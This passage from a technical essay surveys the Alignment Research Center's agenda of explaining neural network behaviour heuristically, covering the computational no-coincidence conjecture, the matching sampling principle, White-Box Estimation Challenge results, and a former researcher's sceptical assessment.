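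The 432-parameter network is a better test of ARC's view than any language model. Its inputs are drawn from a known bell curve, so a failure could not be blamed on unexplained facts about human writing, and it is small enough for many people to try every method they have. Success would not show that the method works at a trillion parameters. But if years of serious effort with the help of advanced AI still produced no way to derive the network's accuracy without running it, the idea that large networks differ from billiard balls only in degree would be much harder to defend.

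## Conjectures that every computational regularity has an explanation

ARC has tried to turn the optimism behind the track-record argument into refutable claims. It starts from the no-coincidence principle, Gowers's claim that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

*A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the digits of π as an example. If they behave like random draws, the share of 3s among the first million should be within about a tenth of a percentage point of 10%. A share of 11% would be more than 30 standard deviations away, and Gowers would expect somebody to be able to explain it. Mathematicians don't expect such an excess because they see no sign of a reason for one.

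A reason in this sense need not be a proof. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and a short heuristic argument predicts how many there are. Near $N$, about one number in $\ln N$ is prime. If the chances for $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime about once in $(\ln N)^2$. But when $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$, so the chance that 2 divides neither is one half instead of one quarter, which doubles the estimate. The chance that 3 divides neither is one third instead of four ninths, which multiplies the estimate by three quarters. The corrections for all the primes together come to

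$$2\times\frac34\times\frac{15}{16}\times\frac{35}{36}\times\cdots\approx1.32$$

Adding up $1.32/(\ln n)^2$ for every $n$ up to 100 million predicts about 440,370 twin prime pairs, and the actual count is 440,312. The predicted total grows without limit, so the argument also gives a reason to expect infinitely many twin primes, though not a proof.

### An awkward case

According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a heuristic explanation about as simple as the statement. He was not convinced in two cases: the fact that $1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, and Carl Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares.

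The Hadamard conjecture worried him more. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. When Matolcsi wrote in 2025, nobody had proved it, and the smallest multiple of 4 for which nobody had found a Hadamard matrix was 668.

Mathematicians have recipes for Hadamard matrices of many sizes. One recipe doubles the size of a matrix by combining three copies of it with a fourth whose signs are reversed. Another gives a matrix whose size is one more than any prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Neither works for 668, because half of 668 is not a multiple of 4, and 667 is 23 × 29. Chance alone also gives no reason to expect a matrix of that size. By a rough count that treats pairs of rows as independent, apart from a rule about odd and even numbers,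 the expected number of Hadamard matrices is large up to size 40 but less than one from size 44 on.

Each recipe explains why grids exist at some sizes, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple reason why one should exist at every size. Mathematicians still overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true. According to Matolcsi, ARC is more or less committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. A proof that worked through many unrelated cases would count against Gowers's principle if no simpler explanation ever turned up.

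### A conjecture about circuits

People can disagree about which coincidences are outrageous and what counts as a reason. In 2023 ARC formulated a conjecture that makes both precise for programs called reversible circuits. A reversible circuit is made of logic gates and gives a different output for every input, so it only shuffles the possible strings of bits.

Suppose a reversible circuit $C$ takes in $3n$ bits and puts out $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a verifier $V$, an algorithm that runs efficiently, or in what computer scientists call polynomial time. It takes in $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, and it meets two conditions:

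- For every $C$ with property $P$, there is some $\pi$ of polynomial length that makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

With $n=10$, the circuit shuffles strings of 30 bits, and $2^{20}$, or about a million, of the inputs end in ten zeros. Computer scientists conjecture that a random reversible circuit behaves much like a random shuffle. If so, each of those inputs has one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is

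$$\left(1-2^{-10}\right)^{2^{20}}\approx e^{-1024}\approx10^{-445}$$

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, every input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has it for a reason that fits in a short string and that a computer can check.

ARC's recipe for a random circuit uses $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, each acting on three wires. At $n=10$, this allows about $10^{6400}$ circuits, enough that some should have the property by chance. At $n=16$, it allows about $10^{27,900}$ circuits, but each has only about a $10^{-28,500}$ chance of having the property, so we should not expect even one to have it by luck. Hilton explains that the principle was never meant to cover ordinary luck. Ten bits can pick out one of about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance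 of coming true, about ten will, and those need no explanation.

ARC chose this property because a verifier cannot easily test it by sampling. An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, which a verifier could handle without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. With the new property and $n=100$, a random input ending in 100 zeros has only about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of revealing a violation.

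### What would refute it

A single circuit could not refute the conjecture, because someone could build the right answer for that circuit into the verifier. A refutation would have to show that every possible verifier fails on ever larger circuits, either by accepting more than 1% of random circuits or by rejecting some circuits that have the property, whatever short advice it is given.

Counterexamples to the conjecture would be hard to produce. Anyone who presented a family of such circuits, with a proof that they all have the property, would have supplied a short reason that a verifier could check. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, replies that a disproof could show that every verifier has a counterexample without exhibiting one. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property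 by pure luck.

The conjecture is most likely to fail on circuits that have the property but no short proof of it. Such circuits must exist unless NP equals coNP, the class of questions for which a computer can efficiently check evidence for a "no" answer. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, so ARC relies on the difference between a proof and a weaker kind of reason.

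For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first ten bits alone and scrambles the other 20. An input ending in ten zeros has only 1,024 possible versions of its last 20 bits, and on average one of them gives an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 37%. Advice identifying the ten untouched bits makes the property unsurprising without proving it, and ARC thinks the verifier should accept.

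It is unclear whether this leeway is enough. ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Sceptics could try to use this result to argue against the conjecture, because if someone could strengthen it efficiently enough to remove all of the verifier's errors, it would imply NP = coNP.

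ARC's experiments mildly support the conjecture. According to Neyman, small circuits chosen at random from those with the property have very obvious structure that produces it. But small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find. *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes that by 2025 ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while.

### Scrambled circuits

Obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works, might seem to threaten the conjecture. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore obfuscating reversible circuits by repeatedly replacing small pieces with different ones that do the same thing. Someone could take the circuit that flips every bit and scramble it until it looked random. It would still have the property, but the reason would no longer be visible.

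But the reason would still exist. The advice could list the replacements in reverse order. The verifier would check each replacement by trying every input to the small piece of the circuit it changes, and would end up with the original circuit. The advice would be short enough if the scrambling took at most a polynomial number of steps, as any practical method must. It couldn't make the verifier accept a circuit that lacks the property, because none of the replacements changes what the circuit does.

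The conjecture only requires that the advice exists, so practical obfuscation is compatible with it. But obfuscation could prevent someone from finding the advice by examining the scrambled circuit.

ARC regards a trained network's low loss as the outrageous coincidence, since a network with random weights would almost never achieve it. If the conjecture were false, ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction. Even if true, the conjecture would not establish that networks are explainable, because it concerns a single all-or-nothing property of circuits and allows polynomial advice, which could be far longer than the circuit. ARC suspects, however, that advice only slightly longer than the circuit is enough.

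### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned to a claim that applies directly to networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls it the matching sampling principle. Roughly, someone with the right explanation of a network should be able to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computing.

To state it more exactly, let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$. The input has two parts, a context $c$ and a random part $x$. For a chess program, $c$ could be a position and $x$ the random numbers that the players use from then on. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every setting of $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of $\theta$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator may use about as much computing as $1/\varepsilon^2$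 runs of the network, and it must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error from running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times for each context and taking the mean. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the estimator gets the computing time of 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as the mean of 10,000 samples. The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer, because the explanation has no room to list answers for every possible context.

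The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a program with 100 input bits outputs 0 on average, but a test of 100 inputs gives 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of about 1, while a mechanistic estimator would answer $100/2^{100}$, because the argument gives no reason to expect the untested inputs to resemble the tested ones. If the program does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator would need that explanation to give the right answer.

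ARC defends the principle by considering how the simple argument could be wrong. Suppose it predicts an average of 0.5, but sampling shows 0.49. Several parts of the program may use the same input, which correlates them, and the explanation can include this correlation. Or perhaps only ten of the 100 input bits matter, and the output is 1 for about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That could easily occur by chance and has no explanation. But an estimator given the ten relevant bits can check all 1,024 cases, while sampling would take about 10,000 runs to detect the difference.

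ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some programs have no structure to exploit. It expects to do much better on programs with a lot of structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

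The principle covers every architecture, including one that can run any program for up to a million steps, so it would be false if no mechanistic estimator could match sampling for even one kind of program. In practice, refuting it would also require the critic and ARC to agree on what "mechanistic" means.

### Random networks and random products

ARC began with problems in which nothing has been learned and the explanation can be empty. One is to estimate, given several arrows drawn in random directions, the probability that another random arrow is within 90 degrees of all of them. This probability is the average of a product with one factor for each given arrow, where the factor is 1 if the angle is small enough and 0 if not. ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and, after each step, replaces the result with the closest polynomial of limited degree to keep the calculation manageable.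 The method matches sampling in theory and in practice.

ARC has since developed fairly general methods for such random products. These methods also estimate the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logic formula, as well as the permanent of a random grid of 1s and −1s. A permanent is calculated like a determinant, but with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus. Computer scientists know of no efficient way to calculate it exactly.

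For random networks, ARC tracks the statistics of the activations from layer to layer. If the input to a neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. The averages for one layer give the averages for the next, but using averages alone can give wrong answers. For example, if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are random bits, multiplying the chance of ($x_1$ and $x_2$) by the chance of ($x_2$ and $x_3$) gives 1/16, but the chance that both are true is 1/8, because both depend on $x_2$. ARC therefore also tracks how pairs and larger groups of neurons vary together, and includes larger groups when more computation is available.

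ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) reports that these methods beat sampling on very wide random networks but break down as the number of layers grows. ARC ran the challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd, inviting outsiders to improve on these methods for a prize pool of at least $100,000. Contestants wrote programs that take in the weights of a random network and estimate its average output on inputs drawn from a bell curve. They could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling entirely.

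### What contestants found

The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and contestants could use about as much compute on each network as 65,000 runs would take. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published methods with the help of a language model. The scores below are squared errors, so lower is better, and the organisers reduced them for entries that used less compute than allowed.

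| Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's fixed, evenly spread inputs | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi's evenly spread inputs with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi's method without sampling | 16.5 |
| Top public entry, method unpublished | 0.18 |

The leading published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a set of inputs spread so evenly that it beats plain sampling by a factor of 4.2, even though the set is the same for every network. Mechanistic analysis still helped as a supplement. Team Puffi calculated the statistics of the first nine layers and used them to correct the sampled answer, which cut the squared error by about 18%. The team's mechanistic method did worse than plain sampling when used alone.

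Depth seems to be the main problem, as ARC had said. In a separate experiment, jamesrahenry compared a simple mechanistic calculation with plain sampling, using the same small amount of computing for each. In networks with 12 layers, the calculation was more accurate at every width tested. Sampling caught up before 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, but not until at least 48 layers in networks 1,024 wide. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about equally accurate. More computing keeps improving sampling but doesn't reduce the errors in a fixed mechanistic approximation.

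These results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a good enough method exists, not that anyone has found it. But they are a setback for ARC's expectation about the best methods. ARC thinks the principle nearly implies that a mechanistic estimator can match clever sampling too, since a clever sampling scheme is itself a program with random inputs. The published entries are far from showing that a mechanistic estimator can do this.

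Another participant proved, for an idealised version of the problem, that no fixed set of about 66,000 inputs with positive weights can do much better than the evenly spread ones. The unpublished top entry's raw error is about five times smaller than theirs, so jamesrahenry suspects that it adapts to each network. If it does, that would support ARC's more general point that knowing a network's structure helps, whether or not the method uses sampling.

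According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed to submissions on 17 October. Wider and shallower networks should suit mechanistic methods, so Phase 2 is a fairer test of whether these methods can win, but it tests less rigorously whether they work on deep networks.

### What is missing for trained networks

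Trained networks are harder to analyze than random ones. In a wide random network, the joint variation of a group of neurons usually matters less as the group gets larger, so ARC can ignore large groups. Training can make the joint variation of a large group matter more than that of any small one.

As of 2025, the closest ARC had come to explaining a trained network was a case with one very wide hidden layer, where training changed only the weights after that layer. Its method records in the explanation how the output depends on combinations of inputs, then sums a long series of terms built from that record. ARC believed it could build the record during training, but could sum the series quickly enough only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

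ARC had no solution even for random recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Reusing weights makes interesting structure much more likely to arise by chance. The *AlgZoo* networks that find the second-largest number are both recurrent and trained, so they combine two unsolved problems. ARC hopes to start from a good estimator for random networks and work out how to adapt it at each step of training, but it says that even tiny trained networks are challenging.

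### The cost of finding an explanation

Developers can use an explanation only if it can be found, so ARC needs its second conjecture, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it through training. In the version ARC calls "train and explain", every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure that takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the developer's computing bill would double. The explaining procedure is given the same random numbers as the training procedure, so it can follow every step and add to the explanation as the network develops.

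An explainer that can watch training has a large advantage over one that sees only the final weights. Multiplying two large primes takes a computer an instant, but recovering them from the product can be infeasible. Someone who watched the multiplication would already know them. Likewise, if a training procedure built a simple circuit and then scrambled it, the explainer would have seen the simple version. If the procedure tried a million random networks and kept the one with the highest average output, the explainer could report that the network was chosen this way, which nobody could work out from the weights alone.

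However, the explainer has to be present from the start of training. Matolcsi points out that a company might only adapt a model it trained years earlier, and that ARC might then have to ask it to train a new one from scratch.

Christiano's main reason for the bet is the history of mathematics, which is some evidence for it, but mathematicians were usually looking for patterns they could understand. Gradient descent optimizes only for a lower loss. It calculates how much each weight affects the loss, using about as much compute as a few runs of the network, without working out why. Explaining why may require accounting for how weights interact, and a trillion weights form about $5\times10^{23}$ pairs.

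The history of physics is also evidence against the bet. Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity with a simple measurement, 46 years before anyone explained it. ARC could fairly reply that he saw only the result, while its explainer would have access to every step of training. That reply is strongest if each step makes a small change with a simple explanation. Nobody has shown that training usually works that way, and Christiano puts the probability that explanations are computationally feasible at less than 50%.

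ARC suggests one way an explainer might keep up with training. If a network contains structure that would mislead an estimator, someone who understood that structure could use it to describe the network more briefly. The explainer could therefore look for a compressed version of the network, then apply an estimator designed for networks that can't be compressed further. ARC says it is unclear whether a computer could find the compressed version as fast as training finds the network.

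### Matolcsi's assessment

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical. He gives the ambitious version of the programme about zero chance of success, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He compares the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, where the team studying tiny networks is laying bricks in Liverpool and the team discussing how to use explanations that nobody yet knows how to write is planning the road in New York.

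He doubted that anyone could create a formal language for heuristic arguments, which mathematicians have used for centuries without one. He also expected an automated search to waste time on the wrong facts, and saw no way to handle empirical regularities. Most of these objections are that ARC is attempting an enormous task with very little to build on, not that the task is impossible.

Matolcsi's estimate deserves weight because he worked at ARC, but it is not quite an ordinary probability, since he says the stakes are so high that any figure above zero would oblige him to go back. His critique also predates much of the work on matching sampling, and when Christiano answered it in 2026, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. At least one other vocal critic of the agenda, who had spent about three months at ARC, has moved in the opposite direction, partly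 retracting their criticism in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*.

Matolcsi said he would be impressed if ARC explained the small networks for a single task, such as finding the second-largest number, but would want to look closely at the method. If one method explained several small networks that do different tasks, he would be extremely surprised and would begin to hope that it could work on realistic models.
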